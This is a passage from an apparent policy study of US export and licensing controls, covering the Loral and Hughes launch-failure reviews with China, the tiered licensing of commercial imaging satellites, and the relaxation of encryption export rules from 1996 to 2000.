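The third and worst crash came on 15 February 1996, when a new model of Long March rocket tipped over at launch and hit a hillside near the Xichang launch centre, destroying a village. China reported six deaths, and other accounts put the number at about 100. The rocket was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite made by Space Systems/Loral. The State Department's licences for the satellite, issued in 1992 and 1993, did not cover a failure investigation.

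China's investigators blamed a broken connection in one part of the guidance system. Insurers refused to rely on that finding alone and demanded an outside review, which a senior Loral engineer agreed to lead. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and the German firm Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired experts from Intelsat, British Aerospace and General Dynamics. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing in April and May, without a licence or any US government monitor. The reviewers thought the Chinese explanation did not fit the flight data and suggested the fault might lie elsewhere in the guidance system. In May a Loral employee faxed their report to the Chinese launch company. Tests that summer showed that one of the reviewers' alternative explanations was right.

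No American official had approved any of this. A Defense Department analyst learned of the report from a trade newspaper. Loral then disclosed its part to the government, and the State Department ordered the companies to stop. Loral maintained it had conveyed no significant technology, but admitted that the committee had sent its report to China before consulting the State Department.

| | Optus B2, 1992 | Apstar 2, 1995 | Intelsat 708, 1996 |
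|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite maker | Hughes | Hughes | Loral |
| Licensing department | State | Commerce | State |
| Defense monitors | At the launch and at meetings with the Chinese | None | Required at the launch, absent from the review |
| Who approved sharing the findings | Disputed | One Commerce officer, without authority | Nobody |
| Penalty | None | Part of the $32 million Hughes and Boeing settlement | $20 million from Loral; Hughes's role was part of its settlement |

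The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation in 1997, but the cases ended in civil settlements. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a later edition of Kan's report.

Loral never asked Commerce to approve its review, and the State Department had jurisdiction throughout, but accounts of the affair often merge the Loral and Hughes reviews. The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*, for example, states that Commerce approved both. The crash came weeks before Clinton announced the transfer, and Loral sent its report months before the new rules took effect. The 1996 transfer therefore caused neither case. The partial transfer of 1992 contributed to the Hughes case and also explains why two more Commerce-licensed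 launches, in July and August 1996, had no monitors. The safeguards adopted in 1996 closed that gap and stated that failure reviews needed a State Department licence.

Commerce's record after 1996 is too short to prove much. By April 1998 it had issued three licences for launches from China, all with the other agencies' agreement, and in June Reinsch said that nobody had alleged a violation of a satellite licence since the transfer.

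American agencies disagreed about the damage from Loral's review. Kan reports that a classified Defense study concluded in 1997 that the review had harmed national security, while the CIA found no proliferation concerns. In 1998 an interagency team concluded that the greatest worry was China's exposure to Western diagnostic methods, which could make all its rockets and missiles more reliable. Lamb writes that none of the agencies found actual harm, which conflicts with Kan's account of the Defense study. China had more than 20 successful launches in a row after October 1996. The American advice may have helped, but Chinese engineers also tightened quality control after the crash, and the effects of the two can't be separated using the launch record.

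### The Cox Committee and the reversal

In 1990, both houses of Congress voted to move these satellites to Commerce, in a bill that President Bush vetoed for other reasons. Opinion in Congress changed in April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported the criminal investigation. The newspaper also reported that President Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for China that February, despite Justice Department objections, and that Loral's chairman was the Democratic Party's largest individual donor. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that the donations had corruptly influenced the decision.

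In June 1998 the House voted 409 to 10 to create the Cox Committee. Its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved their report that December, and a declassified version appeared in May 1999. The committee found that Hughes and Loral had given China missile design information and know-how without the required State Department licences, which had made China's rockets more reliable and could do the same for its future missiles. In its findings on Loral, it said that the two companies had "deliberately acted without the legally required license". It was more cautious about the military benefit of Hughes's help, because China's deployed missiles did not use fairings and its planned mobile missiles probably would not. Any gain would be in reliability, not range or accuracy, though a fairing might still be useful on a submarine-launched missile.

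The Senate Intelligence Committee reached a similar conclusion in May 1999. It found no evidence that China had built American technology into its deployed intercontinental missiles, and thought help from other countries had probably mattered more. But it believed information from satellite launches enabled China to improve its missiles.

The Clinton administration conceded that companies might have given unauthorised help during failure reviews, and that this help could assist future missiles. But it defended launches from China as in the national interest, provided that controls were strong. It also opposed the Cox Committee's proposal to require every reviewing agency to agree to a licence, which would have given Defense a veto.

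Before either committee published its findings, Congress used the annual defence bill in October 1998 to return satellites to the State Department from 15 March 1999. Companies would need a licence for any failure investigation, and the President would have to certify that a satellite export to China would not measurably improve Chinese missiles. According to Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, the House had wanted to ban satellite exports to China outright, but House and Senate negotiators softened the bill. Clinton signed it but objected that the move was unnecessary and could hamper the industry. Under the State Department's plan, Commerce could comment on licences, and Defense gained a veto that Commerce could not appeal.

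Lamb explains the reversal mainly by politics. Opponents of closer ties with China and State Department officials who wanted their authority back both gained from Republican attacks on Clinton, whom the House was about to impeach. Lamb thinks the new rules hurt security more than they helped it, because the armed forces depend on a healthy satellite industry. The politics explain why Congress acted when it did, but its worry about failure reviews may still have been justified.

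### What the reversal cost American manufacturers

The State Department applied its new authority broadly. It treated both whole satellites and their components as munitions, and it asked foreign operators to sign safeguards agreements for American satellites already in orbit. Companies complained that customers were turning to Europe.

In 2001 the Satellite Industry Association, the industry's trade body, reported that the American share of orders for large commercial communications satellites, measured against Europe's, had fallen from 76 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2000, according to Kan. American makers won 19 orders in 1997 and 13 in 2000. The percentages imply that European orders rose from about six to about 16, so American orders fell even though the total market grew slightly. The association also claimed that California had lost $1.2 billion in potential revenue and more than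 1,000 jobs.

These figures show a real decline, but they are weak evidence of its cause. The association measured from 1997, when the American share was at a peak, and with fewer than 30 orders a year, a few contracts can shift the percentage sharply. Lamb, who thinks the controls did substantial damage, also lists unfavourable exchange rates, new foreign competitors and European governments' support for their own space industries. These would have cost American companies orders even if Commerce had kept control.

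Supporters of the State Department cited a June 2001 GAO study, which found that the two departments took a similar time to review licences. That finding weakens the complaint about delay, but other things may deter foreign buyers, such as needing a new approval for each spare part or fearing that sanctions will stop delivery. A better test would have compared American makers' losses among buyers facing the strictest controls with their losses among close allies, for whom Congress had waived some of the new requirements. The association's totals do not include that comparison.

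In a defence act signed in January 2013, Congress gave the President back the power to move satellites out of the State Department's control, and in 2014 the Obama administration returned most commercial communications satellites and their parts to Commerce. The act still barred exporting them to China or launching them from there. The State Department kept control of American help with launch failure reviews, even for satellites that Commerce had licensed.

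## Satellite imagery licensed by an office that promotes the industry

Congress gave the Commerce Department the job of licensing private imaging satellites, whereas Commerce had to win the licensing of communications satellites from the State Department. The duty to promote the industry developed within Commerce. A 2018 presidential directive led to a more permissive licensing rule in 2020, and in 2022 the licensing staff joined an office that also promotes the space industry.

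Unlike an export licence, which covers a sale to a named buyer, an imaging licence covers a satellite and lets its holder sell pictures for as long as the satellite operates. Officials therefore screen the camera much more closely than the people who buy its pictures.

### Who needs a licence and what it can forbid

The current rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) ("remote sensing" is the legal term for imaging the Earth from orbit). It applies to anyone who operates an imaging satellite from the United States. It also applies to American citizens, permanent residents and companies that operate one anywhere else. The operator is whoever decides what the camera photographs, even if another company owns the spacecraft. Cameras that only help steer a satellite or check its condition are exempt.

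An applicant describes its owners, the satellite's orbit and the camera, including the camera's resolution, which is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. A smaller number means a sharper image. Once the application is complete, Commerce has 60 days to decide. Its officials must presume that the applicant will obey the rules unless they have "specific, credible evidence" that it will not. If they miss the deadline, the applicant can ask for the licence, and officials then have three days to grant it or produce such evidence.

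Within the first week they also place the satellite in one of three tiers, which determine what the licence can forbid.

| Tier | Who already offers equivalent images | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone Commerce does not license, such as a foreign company | Basic legal duties only |
| 2 | Only operators that Commerce licenses | As Tier 1, plus orders to restrict imaging, and a ban on detailed pictures of other satellites without their owners' consent |
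| 3 | Nobody | As Tier 2, plus temporary limits written for that satellite |

Only a Tier 3 licence can contain a special limit on how sharp the images may be or which areas the satellite may photograph. The Defense or State Department proposes these limits. Commerce tries to write them as loosely as possible and checks that they are lawful, but it must accept the other department's judgement of the risk. This gives Defense a stronger position than it had over communications satellites after 1996, when it needed the support of a majority of agencies.

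Israel is the exception, because Congress has barred operators in every tier from distributing images of it sharper than those Commerce has found on the commercial market. According to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, Commerce eased this limit from 2 metres to 0.4 metres after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered sharper images.

The government can also order Tier 2 and Tier 3 operators to stop photographing an area or to hold back the pictures, a power known as shutter control. The Secretary of Defense decides when national security requires it, and the Secretary of State decides when foreign policy does. Neither may delegate the decision. Commerce must pass the order to the companies immediately. A Secretary of Commerce who disagrees can appeal to the President's advisers, but the order stands in the meantime. Under an agreement between the departments,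 orders should cover the smallest area and shortest period necessary, and officials should consider milder steps, such as delaying images or reducing their quality.

### From measuring risk to measuring competition

Before 2020, Commerce wrote permanent limits into licences after private discussions with other departments. It barred American radar satellites, for example, from producing images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. (These satellites build pictures from radar echoes, so they work at night and through cloud.)

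In May 2018 President Trump signed Space Policy Directive 2, which required Commerce to revise its imaging rules to fit a policy of encouraging American leadership in space. At the time, the licensing staff worked in Commerce's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) is the official explanation of the revised rule and describes the events leading to it.

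In 2019 Commerce proposed sorting satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups, with public, somewhat looser limits for the high-risk group. It received 27 comments. Many commenters objected that the criteria would class almost every commercial satellite as high-risk, and some thought the plan could set the industry back by decades. Commerce then adopted a proposal, made by several commenters and its own advisory committee, to sort satellites by whether someone else already offered equivalent images. It called this a "philosophical shift away from a purely risk-based approach". The rule's stated aim, in its first section, is to promote American innovation and leadership in the industry.

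Commerce justified the change by pointing to the growth of foreign competition. In 2006 there were 25 American licences and roughly 29 foreign imaging systems. By 2020 there were 73 American licences, and foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 further systems since 2006. American forces had to hide from those satellites whatever Commerce did. Loosening each limit only after a foreign company had passed it also meant that American companies could at best match their foreign competitors.

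The tier system turns the foreign availability argument into a rule for whole categories of satellite. Tier 1 in effect sets *s*, the chance that a rival would supply a refused buyer, at 100%, and under that assumption a licence adds no harm. In Tier 2, Commerce regulates every seller of equivalent images, so an order to all of them can work.

But *s* should depend on who is buying. The rule treats images as available if anyone other than a government can readily and consistently obtain them. Suppose a European company sells images as sharp as an American satellite's but refuses to serve Russia's army. The American satellite could still fall into Tier 1, even though that army could not simply switch to the European seller. Officials comparing images must consider foreign governments' restrictions, but the listed factors do not include a seller's own choice of customers.

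Commerce can move a satellite to a less restricted tier when foreign companies catch up. It cannot move the satellite back if those companies close or their governments stop the sales, unless the operator asks to change its licence.

Industry influence is unusually visible here because Commerce named the commenters' proposal as the source of its central idea. This partly meets Carpenter and Moss's conditions for capture. The remaining condition is that policy moved away from the public interest, which depends on whether the limits Commerce dropped were still protecting anyone.

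### The limits that expired in 2023

Tier 3 limits last one year, and Commerce can extend them twice if the department that wants them shows they are still needed. They end after three years unless the Secretary of Defense or State personally asks for more time. The first set expired on 19 July 2023, and the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* describes the result. NOAA removed 39 conditions, including all temporary conditions on radar satellites that use the X-band, a range of radio frequencies. For certain kinds of imaging, it also shrank the restricted area to less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface. It kept a few limits at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must renew them every year.

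Foreign availability cannot fully justify these removals. The conditions applied to satellites that had no equivalent anywhere, and they expired on a fixed date whether or not a rival had caught up. Commerce reasoned that the technology would spread eventually, so the armed forces would use the time before the conditions expired to learn how to protect themselves. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Defense Department had not made a compelling case for keeping the expired limits. Defense may have adapted, or it may have found the new burden of proof hard to meet. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Commerce did not publish a detailed list of what it had removed. In either case, Commerce changed the rules deliberately.

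In the same announcement, the office reported that it now issued a licence in 14 days on average, down from 48 in 2020, despite "significant staff reductions". Sorting by tier makes most applications simpler, so faster decisions are not necessarily careless. But Biber expects agencies to favour results they can count, and speed is one of them. The announcement gives no figures for inspections or violations.

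### One office with both duties

The licensing staff joined the Office of Space Commerce in November 2022. The White House's *Department of Commerce* (2026), part of the budget request for fiscal year 2027, lists the office's duties as advocating for the American space industry "both at home and abroad", regulating imaging satellites, and tracking objects in orbit to prevent collisions.

Commerce wrote the looser rules more than two years before the merger, so the merger did not cause them. The rules also set the date when the first Tier 3 limits would expire. The merger could still affect how staff apply the rules, for instance when they judge whether a foreign company's images are equivalent.

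In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Office of Space Commerce moved from NOAA to the office of the Secretary of Commerce, and it now answers directly to the Secretary. Mitchell (2025) reported the plan in *Trump to Sign Order Elevating Office of Space Commerce* before Trump signed the order. A February 2026 staff chart shows licensing and advocacy in separate divisions under one director, Taylor Jordan (Office of Space Commerce, 2026).

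Jordan also kept his previous post as an assistant secretary at NOAA, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Secretary Appoints New Leadership for Office of Space Commerce*. Under the agreement between the departments, whoever holds that post chairs the committee that hears the second stage of disputes over imaging licences. The head of the office that promotes the industry therefore also chairs an appeal body for its licences. His power is limited because the chair must include any conditions that State or Defense considers necessary, and either department can appeal further. He may have more influence when the departments dispute a satellite's tier, because a Tier 1 satellite is exempt from both shutter control and temporary limits.

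The licensing division had two full-time government employees in 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *There Are Better Ways to Streamline Satellite Licensing*, and that year the government dismissed its director and immediately rehired her. A February 2026 staffing chart appears to show a director, two contractors and three vacancies, one of them for a compliance specialist. The division had issued 223 licences by July 2023. With so few people, it would struggle to inspect satellite operators often, even if nobody asked it to favour them. The Federation proposes a new independent agency that would both promote and regulate the space industry, with a firewall between the two functions.

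The office's budget has also shrunk. Congress had provided $65 million a year, but members of Congress wrote in a 2025 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, that the White House budget office had told the licensing office to expect $37 million. The fiscal 2027 request is $11 million. Most of the planned savings appear to come from the collision-prevention work. ISS Tracker's *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS* (2026) reports that the plan would cut 16 posts, presumably from that programme, and leave licensing and advocacy alone.

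Breaking Defense (2025) reported that industry groups representing more than 450 companies asked Congress to protect the office's funding. The lobbying could be a sign that the industry has captured its regulator, but satellite companies also had good reason to want the collision-prevention service, which the cuts would also have cancelled.

### Merten's case that security and commerce both gained

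Merten (2025) makes the strongest recent defence of the American system in *The Commercial-National Security Dilemma*, a study for the non-profit Global TechnoPolitics Forum. He argues that the rules for imaging satellites serve both security and commerce, and recommends them as a model for other dual-use industries, including AI.

Merten studied one industry in one country, using laws, policy documents, academic work and news reports. He examined three changes: the 2020 licensing rule, the 2024 loosening of export controls on space technology, and government programmes that buy commercial images. He judged each by its effects on business, such as market share and innovation, and on security, such as the protection of sensitive technology and advantages over adversaries. He found that the licensing rule helped companies considerably and had "negligible" effects on security.

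Merten's method favours this result. He took his standard of a good policy from earlier studies, most of which hold that existing restrictions are too tight, so a measure that loosened them started with an advantage. None of his security criteria directly measures whether hostile forces use American images. He acknowledges that relevant defence information is secret, that other factors shape policy, that recent changes are hard to evaluate and that the same rules might fail in another industry.

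His main evidence of a benefit is that American X-band radar satellites clearly outperformed Chinese ones in a 2024 ranking, a year after Commerce lifted the limits on the American ones. He calls this a direct consequence of the change. But he gives no ranking from before it, and companies can rarely design and launch better satellites within a year. The limits may have hidden an American lead that already existed. In that case, lifting them helped sales without improving the technology.

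Merten's evidence on government purchases is more persuasive. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, awarded companies contracts worth billions of dollars for satellite images. The contracts contain a shutter control clause, which the agency's officials consider essential. A security agency thus regained by contract some of the control that, by Merten's account of the tiers, the 2020 rule had removed for most companies.

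James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, thinks the United States was too cautious for too long. He argues that its reluctance to sell imaging satellites helped foreign rivals grow and led American companies to lose markets they could have dominated. He adds that selling pictures gives a government more control over access than selling the satellites does. Lewis offers no figures, and other countries also had military reasons to build their own satellites.

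### When images reach a hostile army

The clearest public accusations concern Chinese sellers. In January 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Spacety for supplying radar images of Ukraine to support the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. In April 2025 the State Department accused Chang Guang Satellite Technology of supporting attacks on American interests by Yemen's Houthi movement. Chang Guang denied the accusation. Commerce licensed neither company's satellites, so the 2020 rule played no part. If the accusations are true, they support the rule's premise that hostile forces can buy images elsewhere.

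The evidence against American sellers is weaker. Ukrainian officers told The Atlantic in 2024 that they suspected Russia of ordering images of its targets from American companies, through intermediaries, before missile strikes. Suspicious timing alone does not identify the buyer. If the officers were right, the companies' customer checks failed. American sanctions bar sales to some buyers, but under the imaging rule a foreign contract needs Commerce's approval only if it changes a fact in the licence, such as who controls the camera.

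The 2026 war with Iran was a harder test of the rule's reasoning. After American and Israeli strikes began, the Californian company Planet Labs delayed its images of the Middle East, first by 96 hours and then by 14 days. Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026) reported that the company wanted to prevent adversaries from using the images to attack the United States and its allies. On 4 April Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the conflict area indefinitely, retroactive to 9 March. Its email, quoted by the Free Press Journal, said the government had asked all imaging companies to do this "voluntarily". Another large company, Vantor, told Gohd in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that it had restricted images of parts of the region without a specific government request.

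Planet's stated fear is not evidence that Iran had used its pictures, but the government's request does bear on the 2020 rule. A shutter control order could not have reached Tier 1 companies, because Commerce had reasoned that restricting them would achieve little while foreign companies kept selling. In wartime, officials asked every company to stop anyway, so they apparently thought it would achieve something. Foreign images may have been slower or less frequent, or foreign companies may have been unwilling to sell to Iran. In either case, *s* was below 100%, and the government had to rely on Tier 1 companies to consent to a restriction it had given up the power to impose on them. Besides reducing sales, the restriction cut off independent researchers who had used Planet's images to check claims about the war.

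## Encryption after control passed to the Commerce Department

In 1996, President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, as he did with communications satellites that year. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and medical records, but it can hide the messages of terrorists or foreign armies. By early 2000, American companies could sell encryption of any strength to private buyers in almost every country.

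### When encryption was a munition

Encryption used to be on the Munitions List, and until 1983 every export needed its own State Department licence. The department took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that under the munitions law, the State Department could refuse a sale even if the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. Exporters also had to name the final customer, which software companies selling through resellers often could not do.

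The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the controls had two purposes. Intelligence officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, which they accepted they could not stop. Licence applications also let the government examine each new product closely and try to influence its design.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a maker of encryption software, on a simpler export process. Products that used either of two approved methods, with keys no longer than 40 bits, could be exported through Commerce. The panel found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Stronger products still needed a State Department licence, which banks and American-controlled firms abroad could usually get.

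The limits also weakened encryption inside the United States, where strong products were legal. According to Diffie and Landau, a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive to make. The limits hurt American companies operating abroad too. The panel heard about a multinational that struggled to install encryption at a customer support office in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders apparently copied the office's computer files.

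### Why a 40-bit key was weak

An encryption key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. If the encryption method is well designed, an attacker has to try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys.

That was already too few in 1995, when Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA decrypted a test message to Netscape's online shop. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers for eight days. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every key.

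The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, uses a 56-bit key. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key, so the student's computer would have needed about 2,750 years. But many machines can share the work, and a chip built only to test keys is far faster than a general-purpose computer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in under three days with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. By then many customers wanted 128-bit keys, which nobody can break by trying every possibility.

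Public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without already sharing one, needs much longer keys than ordinary encryption because an attacker can solve a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number, instead of trying every key. The 1992 short cut limited these keys to 512 bits. Diffie and Landau treat a public key of about 650 bits as equivalent to an ordinary 64-bit key, so a 512-bit public key was weaker than an ordinary 64-bit key.

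Even 40-bit encryption could hamper the NSA, because its equipment has only a fraction of a second to select a message for recording and can't do so without reading it. Diffie and Landau argue that if even a few percent of the world's traffic had used weak encryption, the NSA would have had great difficulty sorting it. The agency therefore had reason to worry about cheap, ordinary products as well as unbreakable ones.

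### The transfer of November 1996

Clinton's *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* of 15 November 1996 moved encryption to the Commerce Control List, except for products designed for military use. He cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the economic importance of the market. He also said that Commerce could control these exports without compromising national security under the terms of an executive order he issued the same day, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996).

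The order gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, the right to review every encryption application and to vote in the committees that settle disputes. It also removed the procedures that let exporters claim a licence because similar products were available abroad. Commerce could still consider foreign availability but was not obliged to act on it. Clinton reasoned that exports could do harm even if foreign equivalents existed, and that arguing about foreign availability in court could reveal secrets.

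The order also told officials to control encryption software because of what it does, and not to treat it as information. Under the accompanying memorandum, anyone who posted encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it, unless they took precautions against foreign downloads. Commerce did not restrict printed code. MIT Press had already published the full code of the encryption program PGP as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government had not challenged the publication.

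According to Diffie and Landau, the State Department staff who handled encryption licences also moved to Commerce, so observers expected little real change. On paper, the new system was in some ways stricter than Commerce's usual one, because it added a law enforcement agency and weakened the exporters' best argument.

### Easier exports in return for access to keys

The government did promote one kind of encryption, key recovery, in which an approved agent holds a copy of the user's key or another means of unlocking the data. Officials with legal authority can then read the messages without the user's knowledge. *Encryption Policy*, a September 1996 memorandum by Deutch, then Director of Central Intelligence, recommended three actions to promote such products. An earlier attempt, the Clipper standard of 1993, had given federal agencies the keys and attracted few users.

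*Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), took effect on 30 December. It let companies export key recovery products of any strength after a single review, except to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Companies could also export ordinary 56-bit products for two years if they submitted a plan for developing or marketing key recovery. Commerce would check their progress every six months before renewing the permission.

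The commercial reward therefore served an intelligence aim, because companies earned it by selling products that American agencies could read. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that the plan would create a worldwide system of government surveillance without privacy safeguards.

The offer ended before its two years were up. In September 1998 the White House dropped the requirement for key recovery plans and opened 56-bit exports generally, as set out in its fact sheet *Administration Updates Encryption Policy*, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key. Companies could also sell encryption of any strength to insurers, health organisations and online merchants in 45 countries, and to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms almost everywhere.

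### The rule of January 2000

In September 1999 the administration went much further. The new rule, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000 and largely stopped using key length to decide what companies could export. It set different terms for different products and buyers:

| Product or buyer | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|
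| Retail products, for any buyer | Submit the product for one review |
| Other products, for private buyers | Submit the product for one review |
| Other products, for foreign governments | Get a licence |
| Publicly available source code, free of royalties | Tell Commerce where it was posted |
| Any product, for the seven barred states | Existing restrictions continued |

A company could start selling to private buyers 30 days after submitting a complete request, unless Commerce told it otherwise. The bureau said the review was meant to classify products, not to delay or refuse sales. The government now screened the product instead of each buyer, much as it later would for imaging satellites. However, some exporters had to report their sales afterwards.

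To count as retail, a product had to be widely available and need little support from the seller. This excluded equipment for large communications networks. Diffie and Landau point out that national networks are the main target of American interception. The rule therefore gave up much of the control over individuals and companies while protecting some of the NSA's most valuable sources.

Commerce has loosened the rules further since then. In 2002, its Bureau of Industry and Security began allowing companies to export mass-market products with keys above 64 bits to most destinations without a licence, after a 30-day review. Companies now classify most ordinary products themselves. Commerce still requires licences for some sales to foreign governments, including sales of certain network equipment and code-breaking tools, and it restricts exports to embargoed countries. The State Department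 still controls military encryption. Commerce also still licenses some other software, and in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access to two AI models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

### Why the government gave way

Commerce's duty to promote trade is an obvious possible explanation for its looser encryption controls. Its press release on the December 1998 rules, *Commerce Updates Export Controls on Encryption Products*, presented them as a way to help American businesses compete. But the department's annual report on foreign policy controls, written around the same time, disputed exporters' claims. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, a chapter of that report, counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. It concluded that American products were generally better and that neither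 controls nor foreign rivals seriously threatened their dominance.

The department's tone had changed a year later, when the same bureau's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* cited the growing development of foreign encryption as a reason for the new policy. The market may have changed in the meantime, but the President's policy had also changed, and an agency has to defend the policy it carries out. The later report gives no new count of foreign products.

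Commerce also refused very few applications before the big relaxation. It received 1,753 encryption applications in fiscal year 1998, approved 1,575, refused 13 and returned the rest without a decision. The next year it refused 20 of 1,749. These figures understate the effect of the controls, because companies designed weaker products to avoid needing a licence.

James Lewis, whom both the 1996 and 2000 rules name as Commerce's contact, now writes for CEPA that foreign software companies were displacing American ones until the controls ended. That conflicts with what his department reported at the time. Both accounts could be partly true if foreign companies were gaining among security specialists while American companies still led in general software. Commerce did report that some foreign producers used American controls as a selling point.

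Foreign competition clearly explains why the United States loosened its encryption export rules further in mid-2000. It had tried to limit that competition through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 33 members agreed in December 1998 to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits, closing a loophole that had let them export such software at any strength. But Diffie and Landau report that European governments grew less cooperative after learning about Echelon, an American-led interception network that they suspected of commercial spying. In June 2000 the European Union freed encryption trade among its members and close partners. Within weeks, the White House announced in *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) that it was ending licences for exports to the same group, citing the need to keep American industry competitive.

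Two lawsuits challenged the controls as limits on free speech. In one, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish the code of an encryption method he had written, argued that requiring a licence violated the First Amendment. He won in a federal district court and, in May 1999, in an appeals court. The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. According to Diffie and Landau, the government then persuaded the court that the new rules had made the case moot, avoiding a possible defeat in the Supreme Court.

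Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. He sued and lost in district court in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules, which the decision came too late to influence. Bernstein's victory may explain why Commerce stopped requiring licences for public source code, but it can't explain why the government also relaxed controls on finished commercial products, which neither plaintiff was trying to sell.

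The National Research Council's panel is harder to dismiss as a voice for industry, since 13 of its 16 members had security clearances and many critics of the government had expected it to support official policy. Instead, it found that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It judged that the controls had slowed the spread of products but could not stop knowledge from spreading, and it recommended loosening them gradually and making 56-bit DES easy to export. The government rejected this advice at first, but it freed 56-bit products two years later and in 2000 went well beyond the panel's proposals.

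The most immediate pressure in 1999 came from Congress. The SAFE bill, which would have freed most encryption exports, had passed five House committees and was heading for a vote by the full House. Diffie and Landau think the administration gave way because a statute would have taken the rules out of its control. They add that Vice President Gore, who was running for President, needed support in Silicon Valley.

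In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre denied that corporate pressure was behind the change in policy. He said that his department had written the first draft of the strategy because it depended on computer networks more than anyone and needed strong encryption itself. When a reporter asked why sales to governments would still need licences, Hamre answered, "Because we insisted on it." He also objected that the SAFE bill would have ended the product reviews and sales reports that his department needed.

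Hamre was defending a policy the President had already adopted, so his support is weak evidence, like that of the officials who defended the satellite transfer. But Defense kept the controls it said it cared about. Most likely, Congress forced the timing, and Defense's own need for secure commercial software made the change easier to accept. The industry lobbied for the result, but anyone alleging capture would have to explain why the cleared panel had also recommended moving in that direction.

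### How often wiretaps meet encryption

Attorney General Janet Reno acknowledged at the 1999 briefing that the new policy would lead more criminals and terrorists to use encryption. Since 2000, American courts have counted how often wiretaps encounter encryption. The Verge's *Government wiretaps were foiled by encryption for the first time in 2012* reports 109 cases from 2000 to 2011, and investigators could still read the messages in all of them. The courts' later figures, which combine federal and state wiretaps, are very different.

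| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Share | Not deciphered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% | At least 4 |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 26% | 533 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% | 486 |

The figures for 2015 come from The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) and those for 2025 from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. The 2025 share is probably an underestimate because prosecutors sent no data on 329 of that year's wiretaps. Excluding those wiretaps raises the share to 37 percent.

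For about 15 years after the 2000 rule, strong encryption was easy to export and rarely obstructed a wiretap. That began to change around 2016. Sophos, a security company, reports that wiretap cases involving encryption rose from seven to 57 that year, apparently counting state wiretaps only, and that investigators failed to overcome the encryption in 48 of them. In the same year, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and receiver can unlock, for all its users. The problem grew when popular apps applied encryption automatically.

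The relaxation helped make that possible because an American company could now offer the same strong encryption worldwide. But the figures don't measure how much of the rise the relaxation caused. Wiretaps by American police mostly target people in the United States, where strong encryption was never illegal, and app makers in other countries could have supplied strong encryption too.

Law enforcement officials think the counts miss much of the problem. An FBI spokesman said in 2016, as The Washington Times reported, that agents do not waste time on wiretaps they expect encryption to defeat. He suggested looking instead at how often FBI laboratories fail to open locked devices. Authorised wiretaps fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2025, which fits his account, but other causes contributed. The Drug Enforcement Administration had worked through a backlog of cases in 2024, and its wiretaps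 then fell from 1,157 to 416. Prosecutors may also fill in the reporting form differently, according to a 2021 Federal Judicial Center study quoted in Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping*.

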